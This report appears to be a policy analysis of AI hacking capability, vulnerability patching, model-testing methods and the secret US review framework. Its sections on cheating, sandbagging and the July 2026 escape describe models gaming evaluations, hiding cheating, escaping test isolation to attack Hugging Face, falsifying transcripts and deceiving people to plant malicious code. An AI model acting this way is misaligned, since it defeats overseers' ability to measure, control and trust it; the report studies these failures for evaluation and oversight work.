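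Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when the article came out. It had already conceded much of the point about workload in May, when it wrote that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which lets a project request a free scan and sort through the findings itself. This avoids Anthropic's shortage of reviewers by giving the checking to maintainers, who are also short of time.

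### The year's flood of vulnerabilities

VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November, so Anthropic's 442 were about 0.5% of them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) put the total above 100,000 by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws.

At that rate, attackers would have used about six of the 442 flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck knows of two that were used, including a critical flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that let strangers read its database. The difference is too small to show that patches arrived in time or that the flaws Anthropic found were unusually harmless. Many of the flaws are also recent, and attackers may still use them.

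Large companies have coped better with the volume than volunteers have. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). That is more than twice as many as open-source maintainers had patched from all of Anthropic's reports. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security tool. Anthropic attributes the contrast with open-source maintainers to the fact that these businesses were repairing their own code.

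### The clearinghouse since July

If attackers use only one or two flaws in every hundred, defenders gain a lot by knowing which ones to fix first. Guidance on this may be the most useful thing the clearinghouse can offer. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help with setting priorities.

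Section 2(d) of the order created Gold Eagle, which launched in July. At the launch, a White House official said it was already taking in and validating flaws. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that engineers from government and industry would rank and fix them, and that the administrators were still building a way to share the details without leaks.

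The procedure was clearer by September. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle handles reports of flaws found with AI, removes duplicates and discloses the confirmed flaws to vendors through VINCE, CISA's existing platform. People who find flaws by traditional means still report them to VINCE directly. CISA recommends that organisations rank flaws automatically wherever possible, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, has called for "ruthless prioritization".

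Little is public about who takes part in Gold Eagle. The White House mentioned open-source partners and infrastructure companies at the launch but named none. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) expected Anthropic to join. In July, Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) said it was still unclear how a company could join. Neither the launch announcement nor Wiley Rein's September note gives the number of flaws received, confirmed or patched. Without such figures, outsiders cannot judge whether Gold Eagle has reduced the backlog or only added another step before reports reach the maintainer.

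Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share threat information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The White House official said in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the act was not renewed.

### Scanning as a substitute for vetting

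Judging by the open-source record, defenders are unlikely to repair every flaw that Heron can find before someone misuses the model, so its hacking ability still seems worth testing. Maintainers patched 532 of the flaws in Anthropic's reports between 22 May and 2 November, or about 100 a month. At that pace, the 4,458 outstanding reports would take almost four years to clear, and nearly two years even if half of them were false alarms. In mid-2026, open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Maintainers may be repairing the worst flaws first, in which case safety is improving faster than the patch count, but an attacker could still get into a hospital's systems through a single unpatched flaw.

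Some attacks do not need a flaw in the target's software. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Patching the bank's software would not have prevented this attack. A vulnerability scan also does not measure what information Heron can provide about growing a virus, or whether it stays within its instructions when it works alone.

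A better argument for scanning is that giving defenders early access to a model does more good than delaying its release. Anthropic wrote in May that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos, and that none yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. On that view, delay only postpones the danger, while defenders who have the model can reduce it. The repairs to Firefox and wolfSSL support this. The argument is also a good objection to any review that keeps a model from defenders during testing, as the order's 30-day period might.

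But Glasswing's partners had a head start only because Anthropic withheld Mythos from everyone else. If Anthropic had released the model publicly on 7 April, attackers would have had it the same day. Early access therefore helps defenders only if public release is delayed, and somebody has to test the model to know whether it is dangerous enough to justify a delay. Access also does little good where nobody has time to write patches. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers deal with bug reports. More help of that kind might well protect the hospitals better than giving the model to another hundred organisations.

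## April to December 2026: testing a model's ability to hack

Testers have four main ways to find out whether a model like Heron hacks well enough to justify delaying its release. The more realistic tests cost more to run and are harder to score, but the cheap ones no longer distinguish between the best models.

### From exam questions to real code

The simplest test is a list of questions about computer security, which a program marks against an answer key. A high score shows that a model knows the subject, but not that it can apply that knowledge to a running computer. UK AISI began in 2023 by probing models through chat, and built harder tests as the models improved. A model that can attack a network unaided already has the textbook knowledge, so such questions now reveal little about the best models.

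In capture-the-flag puzzles, such as Cybench's, a model scores by finding a hidden string. Success shows that the model has one particular skill, but not that it could combine twenty such skills in sequence. UK AISI says its expert-level puzzles typically require ten or more years of experience. By May 2026, the institute had almost run out of puzzles hard enough for the newest models.

A cyber range is a simulated company network with a planned chain of weaknesses. Testers record how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end. This shows whether a model can keep a long operation going, recover from mistakes and remember what it has found. UK AISI had two ranges in spring 2026, and by May one model had completed both.

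The most realistic tests use real software. In some, the flaw is already known and the model has to show that an attacker could exploit it. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome. The best models still fail about half of these tasks at the highest level, so the benchmark remains useful for comparing strong models.

Searching real code for unknown flaws, as Glasswing's partners do, is different because nobody has a full list of the flaws. Engineers can confirm the flaws a model reports but can't count the ones it missed, so the result is a number of flaws rather than a percentage. No model can max out this test while software still contains undiscovered flaws. But models are hard to compare, because once a vendor patches the flaws one model found, the next model searches different code.

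UK AISI's engineers have also used models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own live cloud environment, as they describe in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. The British government's technology department (DSIT) and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) give a reason for such trials in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), which warns that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of real-world performance.

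### Mythos Preview on puzzles and networks

The institute tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release to partners in April. The testers allowed five attempts on the harder puzzles, with up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

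The result on the range was more striking. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to take control of all of it, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

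Mythos Preview failed to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck among the network's ordinary office computers, so the failure doesn't show how well it can attack industrial systems. A few weeks later, the institute received a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

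Ten attempts are a small sample, so the rise from three completions to six could be luck. A model with a true completion rate of 45% has about one chance in four of finishing three times or fewer out of ten, and about the same chance of finishing six times or more. The completions of Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely, however. This is a problem for vetting because the product name had not changed, and a test of Heron in March may be a poor guide to the version that partners receive in May.

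UK AISI uses the puzzles to estimate a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time had been 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

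The puzzles were too easy for the institute to measure by how much. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and always solved the sixth when the testers removed the token cap. With larger budgets, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a horizon. The human times are also uncertain, since the institute timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

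### Kimi K3 and the joint exercise

In July, UK AISI and CAISI used both ExploitBench and The Last Ones to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights became public. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June. These scores include credit for partial progress. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

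The results on The Last Ones, all with a budget of up to 100 million tokens per attempt, were:

| Model | Average steps completed or reached, out of 32 | Full completions in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | not reported | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not reported | 6 |
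| Best US models in July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

K3 was well behind the leaders on average, but its one completion matters more. In April, only a model that Anthropic was withholding from the public could finish this range. By late July, four publicly released closed models had finished it, as had K3, whose weights anyone would soon be able to download.

The table also shows why testers should not rely on puzzles alone. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on its puzzles but completed five fewer steps on the range. A model can apparently catch up on separate skills before it can combine them.

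The range is easier than a real network. It has no defenders and no security tools that respond to an intruder, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. It was also built with a path to the end, which a real network may not have. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone told it to and gave it a way in. Some hospitals may well have networks like that. Nobody knew yet how any of these models would do against a well-defended network, and UK AISI is building ranges with active defences to find out.

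### Why a low score may reflect weak testing

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a model's successes as a lower bound on its capability, and adds that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. A failure, such as the unfinished o1's, is much harder to interpret, because the model may have the skill but the testing may not have drawn it out.

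The computing budget has become the most important part of elicitation for hacking. Until late 2025, testers could cap it with little effect on results, because models tended to lose track of long tasks and waste most of the extra tokens. In March 2026 AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical. About 8% of AISI's tasks in that study were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

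The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In the institute's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If Heron matched this example and the threshold were 20%, Heron would look safe at 2 million tokens but cross the threshold at about 14 million.

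A fixed token cap lowers scores most on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. No model it tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones, so a cap also understates progress between generations.

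More computing does not improve results on every task, and on a healthcare benchmark every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where a model can check its own work, such as by seeing whether an attack succeeded. Testers can add computing until the score stops rising. If it is still rising when the money runs out, the score is only a lower limit on the model's ability. Mythos Preview was still improving on the range at 100 million tokens.

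### Ten attempts and a hundred

Retrying is another form of elicitation, and small success rates add up quickly. Suppose Heron has a 3% chance of solving a certain task on each independent attempt. By the same arithmetic as for Pass@10 in the 2024 tests, its chance of at least one success is:

- over 10 attempts, 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%
- over 100 attempts, 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%

A tester who reports "3%" and an attacker who gets in nearly every time can therefore be describing the same model.

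Now suppose the testers try ten times and Heron never succeeds. Its true success rate, p, could still be well above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which ten straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%

This 26% is the chance of success on each attempt. A model that failed all ten test attempts could be at that limit, and it would then have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once for someone who tried ten more times.

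The testers would need 99 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 3%. With the 50-million-token limit, the institute spent an average of about $10 per attempt, so 99 attempts would cost roughly $1,000 for one task and $40,000 for a benchmark of 40 tasks. That is a small sum for a government, but a range costs more per attempt, and testers may have only a few days for a review.

The calculation is better suited to attacks that can be retried unnoticed. Someone who searches a copy of the hospital program for flaws can fail a thousand times without anybody noticing, but a failed attempt inside a live network may alert the defenders, and the attacker may not get another try. Testers should therefore report the success rate for a single attempt as well as for many, along with the budget. Nobody outside the process can check the rates or the budget for the order's classified benchmark.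 The benchmark is part of a voluntary framework that the White House completed by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Cheating

A model's success on a test is good evidence of its ability only if it did the task as intended. In late 2025 the Commerce centre used an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating, which it defines as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it. Some models had found the answers online. Others had satisfied the scoring program without doing the intended task. For example, one crashed a server instead of using the flaw under test.

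NIST reports that at least 0.3% of the centre's records for Cybench contained a success due to cheating, as did at least 4.8% of its records for an internal benchmark of known software flaws. The effect on a Cybench score is trivial, but an error of nearly five points could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

UK AISI looked at attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. In July 2026, its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had examined for this behaviour had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. More capable models did not cheat more often, so the institute suspected that the details of training matter more than ability.

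When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also poor evidence, because it often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it.

The institute reads the transcripts behind its published results by hand, and as far as it knows, it has not missed any cheating that inflated those results. A short review before release may not leave time for this. Cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Pass rates alone would not reveal the problem because, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out, they show what a model solved but not how.

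CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends that other testers search transcripts with several AI reviewers. The reviewers should at first flag too much rather than too little, and people should check what they flag. The reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solution. The document also recommends stating the rules clearly in the prompt and counting a success that breaks them as a failure.

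The centre changed its own tests as well. It now runs coding tests without internet access, and in hacking tests it lets models install software packages and visit only approved sites. It also relaxed a rule that had forbidden models to look up any extra information. A human researcher would normally download the program's source code and study it. Such a rule prevents some cheating but can make a model look weaker than it would be if an attacker used it.

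### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test could deliberately score below its real ability, which testers call sandbagging. It could also behave more cautiously than in ordinary use, or take the test for a game and act more recklessly than it would if it believed the targets were real. Sandbagging is the most serious of these for vetting because it would make a dangerous model look harmless.

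There is good evidence that models can work out where they are. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, into an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This does not show that the agent would have lowered a score on purpose. None of the hacking results described here contains evidence of deliberate underperformance, though it would be hard to detect if it succeeded.

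Testers have no settled remedy for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. UK AISI compared ten methods of detecting it in late 2025. Testers can also remove identifying details from the test environment, as the institute tried to do with OpenClaw. Better elicitation helps when a model only needs more time or tools, but it may not help when the model is sandbagging.

### The July 2026 escape

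In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data. The test was called ExploitGym. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) explains that it requires models to demonstrate attacks on known vulnerabilities. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Around 700 took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that the benchmark's designers had made impossible by mistake, and had begun looking for a way to cheat. At Hugging Face, they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal answers.

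The attack was unnecessary because they had already worked out how to produce the strings that counted as correct answers. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, but OpenAI's version did not. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the attack did not improve the score.

The episode still undermines the scores. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from that group. If many of the 198 are impossible, even a perfect hacker would score not much more than 78%, so reading the result as a share of 100 would underrate the model. The agents' attempts were also no longer independent. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so the usual way of calculating the chance of success over repeated attempts does not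 apply.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, all on a small scale. This is a problem for testers, who rely on transcripts to detect cheating. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, left much of the analysis of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable, and allowed the company to redact non-public information. They state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

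The break-in was stronger evidence of hacking ability than any result on a range, because the agents found unknown flaws in real systems that people were defending. But it took hundreds of agents and a very large amount of computing, so it is weak evidence of what one user with one copy of the model could do.

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its test environments and now monitors the written reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and UK AISI's cheating results suggest that written reasoning will not always reveal a model's misbehaviour. Staff had noticed early signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not learn of their significance.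 OpenAI is now training models to stop, or ask for clarification, when a task is broken.

UK AISI had its own incident within days. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent deceived people to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

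The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access to mimic a real attacker's conditions, so the agent had not escaped. Some prompts were misconfigured and led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules, but it also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. The institute could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring, as well as checks that each task can be solved as intended. NIST's centre has also issued guidance on preparing for such incidents. In September the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour in simulations and found that it attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The test measures what a model does without permission, which capability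 scores do not.

Safer tests may also be less realistic. An attacker will give Heron full internet access, but a careful tester will now allow only a few sites or none. If Heron fails because it could not download a tool, its score is again only a lower limit on its ability. The institute hopes that finer network controls will preserve most of the realism, but it has not yet shown how much these controls lower scores.

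## August to December 2026: confidential voluntary review and proposals to make it binding

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the order's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models "was complete by the deadline". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with staff from several large companies, including Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies agreed to the framework, but the White House did not publish it.

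### What is known about the framework

The order classifies the hacking benchmark but not the framework. An official still declined to describe the framework's contents, and said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 7 August Protect Democracy (2026), a non-profit, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework's text, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the benchmark or the threshold. It sued four agencies on 1 September because they had produced nothing, and quoted the official's remark in the lawsuit.

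The White House science office then released 132 pages, but almost all of the text was greyed out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages revealed little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups had asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In their letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold some parts.

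Later in September the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the lawsuit. Around the start of November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. No later release of the documents is known.

Everything known about the contents therefore comes from anonymous sources who attended the August meetings or heard about them. Axios gave the fullest account. Nolan added some details, as did *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

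| Subject | What the anonymous sources described | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national-security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" mean |
| Open models | Outside the framework, with no restrictions after release | Whether a developer could submit one anyway |
| Timing | Up to 30 days of review, on a version as close to launch as possible | Whether later changes to the model need a new review |
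| Security | High-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access | Whose employees |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who decides when they disagree |
| Trusted partners | No list and no criteria | Whether foreign governments can qualify |

The exemption for open models is the best-supported detail, because two news organisations reported it separately, though they may have spoken to the same few people. It is less certain that the definitions are missing, since someone who attended a briefing may not have read the whole text.

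The reported definition, if accurate, may be wider than the order's, because the order's threshold concerns only hacking, while "national-security risks" could include help with biological weapons. Dahlkamp and colleagues, however, describe the framework as a way of vetting cybersecurity risks. Heron's developer would have to ask an official whether the framework covers a model that is poor at hacking but expert in virology, and outsiders would not learn the answer.

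Asking for a version close to launch avoids the problem that testers had with the unfinished o1 in 2024. But any warning then arrives after the company has set a launch date, when it has little time to change the model.

A review that starts so late also misses the period when only the developer's staff use the model. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, calls this a loophole. It estimates that in early 2026 top companies' unreleased models were about two months ahead of the public ones. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing in July, and a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent that. Nolan suggests that the reported limit on employees' access might apply to the developer's own staff while the government reviews a model. Even so, it would last 30 days at most.

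### Open models and the NSA's request for "all" models

The exemption applies to models whose weights anyone can download, regardless of price, although Dahlkamp and colleagues call the exempt models lower-cost. A developer cannot recall published weights, so the rule exempts the models for which testing before release matters most.

A practical argument for the exemption is that many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to hand an unreleased model to the US government. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," an adviser at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Commerce centre can test such models without a framework, as it did with K3. American developers of open models, however, could take part in voluntary vetting before release if the framework invited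 them to.

Some of those developers see disadvantages in the exemption. They told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. They also had less chance to influence the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the August preview. Companies with closed but less advanced models apparently fall outside the framework too, but those that missed the meeting cannot check whether they do.

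In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 August that the agency's deputy director wanted it to have access to every model, which is more than the framework seems to cover. The official did not say which companies were taking part, and the remark imposed no duty on developers. Wanting every model is sensible in one respect, because the order relies on developers to ask whether their model is covered, so a dangerous model will go untested if its developer never asks. But the NSA also conducts espionage, and access to "all" models would give it an early look at ones that pose no unusual risk.

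### The request to let US testers go first

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. The request's existence is therefore better established than most of the framework's contents, although no text of it is public.

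A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons: the developers are American companies, and the government wants to secure US systems before partners get the models. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy had not always excluded the British institute, which tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic's partners received it in April.

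Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, and announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. It said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, in the US and abroad, "as quickly as possible". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that his staff did not have access.

The request may follow the order's sequence, in which the US government gets a model before "other trusted partners", with the British institute counted as one of those partners. But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could be trusted partners.

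Suppose the US government takes all 30 days to test Heron, and the developer gives the model to trusted partners on day 31. The British testers would then have no time with it before the partners do, unless the company delays further. That would remove a useful check, because the British institute publishes far more about its hacking tests than the NSA can, and in 2024 the two countries' institutes used different tasks on the same model, so one could notice what the other had missed.

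### Which models the government has held back

Four models are publicly known to have been restricted after the government intervened. The dates come mainly from *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026), the lawsuit, and the companies' statements.

| Model | What the government did | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Imposed export controls on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June | Anthropic withdrew it worldwide and restored it on 1 July |
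| Mythos 5 | Imposed the same controls, then approved a small group of users | It returned first to that group, from 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch | OpenAI gave it to a few partners on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July |
| Mythos 5.1 | Asked Anthropic to let US testers go first | In September only US organisations had it |

The government used a binding power on the first two models and made requests about the others. Three of the four cases happened before the framework existed. The fourth, Mythos 5.1, came afterwards, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor the press reports show that it went through the framework's 30-day review. No developer is yet publicly known to have delayed or changed a model because of a test result under the framework.

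### Strain on the Commerce centre

The Commerce centre has more published experience of testing unreleased models than any other US agency, but its position weakened over the summer. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, about three months after his appointment. Axios reported that Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, would also be the centre's acting director, so the centre had no permanent head when the framework took effect.

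In November the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). The centre was never legally independent, since it belongs to a department whose secretary serves the president. Separate reporting lines still have some value, because officials who both negotiate with a company and supervise the testers can press for a milder or harsher finding before anyone else sees it.

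The evidence on whether the centre may still publish is mixed. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, again from unnamed sources, that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight over who reviews models and how much the public sees. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the administration about it that month, citing the centre's DeepSeek evaluation and arguing that the ability to evaluate frontier AI would only become more important (Budd, 2026).

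The dates do not fit a complete and lasting halt. NIST lists a public assessment of GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the reported instruction. On 23 July the centre and its British counterpart published their results for Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, however, so these reports do not rule out a halt that applied only to American models under voluntary vetting.

### Is it licensing in all but name?

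Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system. No single step creates one, he writes in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but the export controls, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together do. He makes the same claim in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare on 13 October.

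People with quite different politics agree that the order is not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it an involuntary licensing regime in practice as early as 26 June, and Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, used similar words to Nolan in August. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all rely largely on what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

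Under a licensing system, a developer must get permission before release, an official must be able to refuse it, and release without permission must carry a penalty. GPT-5.6 is Conner's best evidence for the first two requirements. OpenAI had planned an open launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On 8 July the administration gave what Axios called a green light, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, after following the request for 13 days. According to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, OpenAI complied but did not want such arrangements to become normal practice in the long run.

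The penalty is harder to establish. Conner says the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests, and treats the controls on Fable 5 as an implicit threat to other companies. The Commerce Department showed that it could act fast, giving Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy. But the immediate cause of the controls was Amazon's report of a way around the safeguards, not a refusal to take part in voluntary vetting. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that the order's classified tests could not have started by then. Conner also accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

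The terms of Fable 5's return look like conditions on a licence. Coleman reports that Anthropic agreed, before the government let the model back, to look for security risks proactively, work with officials on protocols and strengthen the model's filters. But Anthropic negotiated these terms after release, under a power that predated the order.

Conner's description therefore fits June and early July well, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, but it fits the autumn less clearly. Open models are exempt, many smaller companies have not been invited, and no one has reported the government refusing to clear a model under the framework. If there is a licensing system, it applies only to a few large developers of closed models.

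### How a voluntary process exerts pressure

A government can influence a company without threatening it. A source told Axios in August that firms take part to stay in Washington's "good graces". The government is also a large customer, and the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a contract dispute. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says companies often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest, and expects the order to give both industry and the White House more power. A large developer that helps draft the rules may gain an advantage over competitors that cannot read them.

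Suppose the government asks Heron's developer for a 13-day limited launch, as with GPT-5.6, and the company fears that refusing could lead to a 19-day suspension like Fable 5's. A day of suspension is worse than a day of limited launch because existing customers lose a product they rely on. If it does three times as much harm to the company, the full suspension is as bad as 57 days of limited launch. The company should then agree if it puts the chance of suspension above 13/57, or about 23%. The three-to-one ratio is invented, but the example shows why one severe action can lead companies to agree to later requests even if no official mentions the earlier action.

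Compliance alone doesn't prove that companies feel this pressure, since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April without being asked. Conner's case would be much stronger if a company declined voluntary vetting, or released a model over officials' objections, and then lost contracts or faced export controls that weren't applied to similar models. If nothing happened to the company, the process would look truly voluntary. Emails in which officials linked participation to contracts or controls would also settle the question, and the lawsuit might eventually uncover some.

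The missing legal basis matters for the same reason. An agency needs little authority to test a model that a company freely offers, but a good deal more if the company has no real choice. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) asserts that the process has no legal authority "of any kind". The organization's complaint makes the narrower claim that the government has not identified a statute authorizing the process.

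An informal system can also be worse for a company than a formal one. A developer refused a licence can usually demand reasons and appeal to a court, but one that has "volunteered" to wait has no refusal to challenge. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a model approved. Some critics of the current process therefore want binding rules, even though they object to unofficial licensing.

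### Proposals for binding rules

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess the risks of their models, let outsiders test those models and admit evaluators to their offices. The government would be able to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

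Amodei's plan would cover the period when a model is still inside the company, which the August framework does not. Under the order, the government first sees a model shortly before release and cannot stop anything. Under his plan, the government could step in during training, and the waiting period would apply even to a model that the company never sold.

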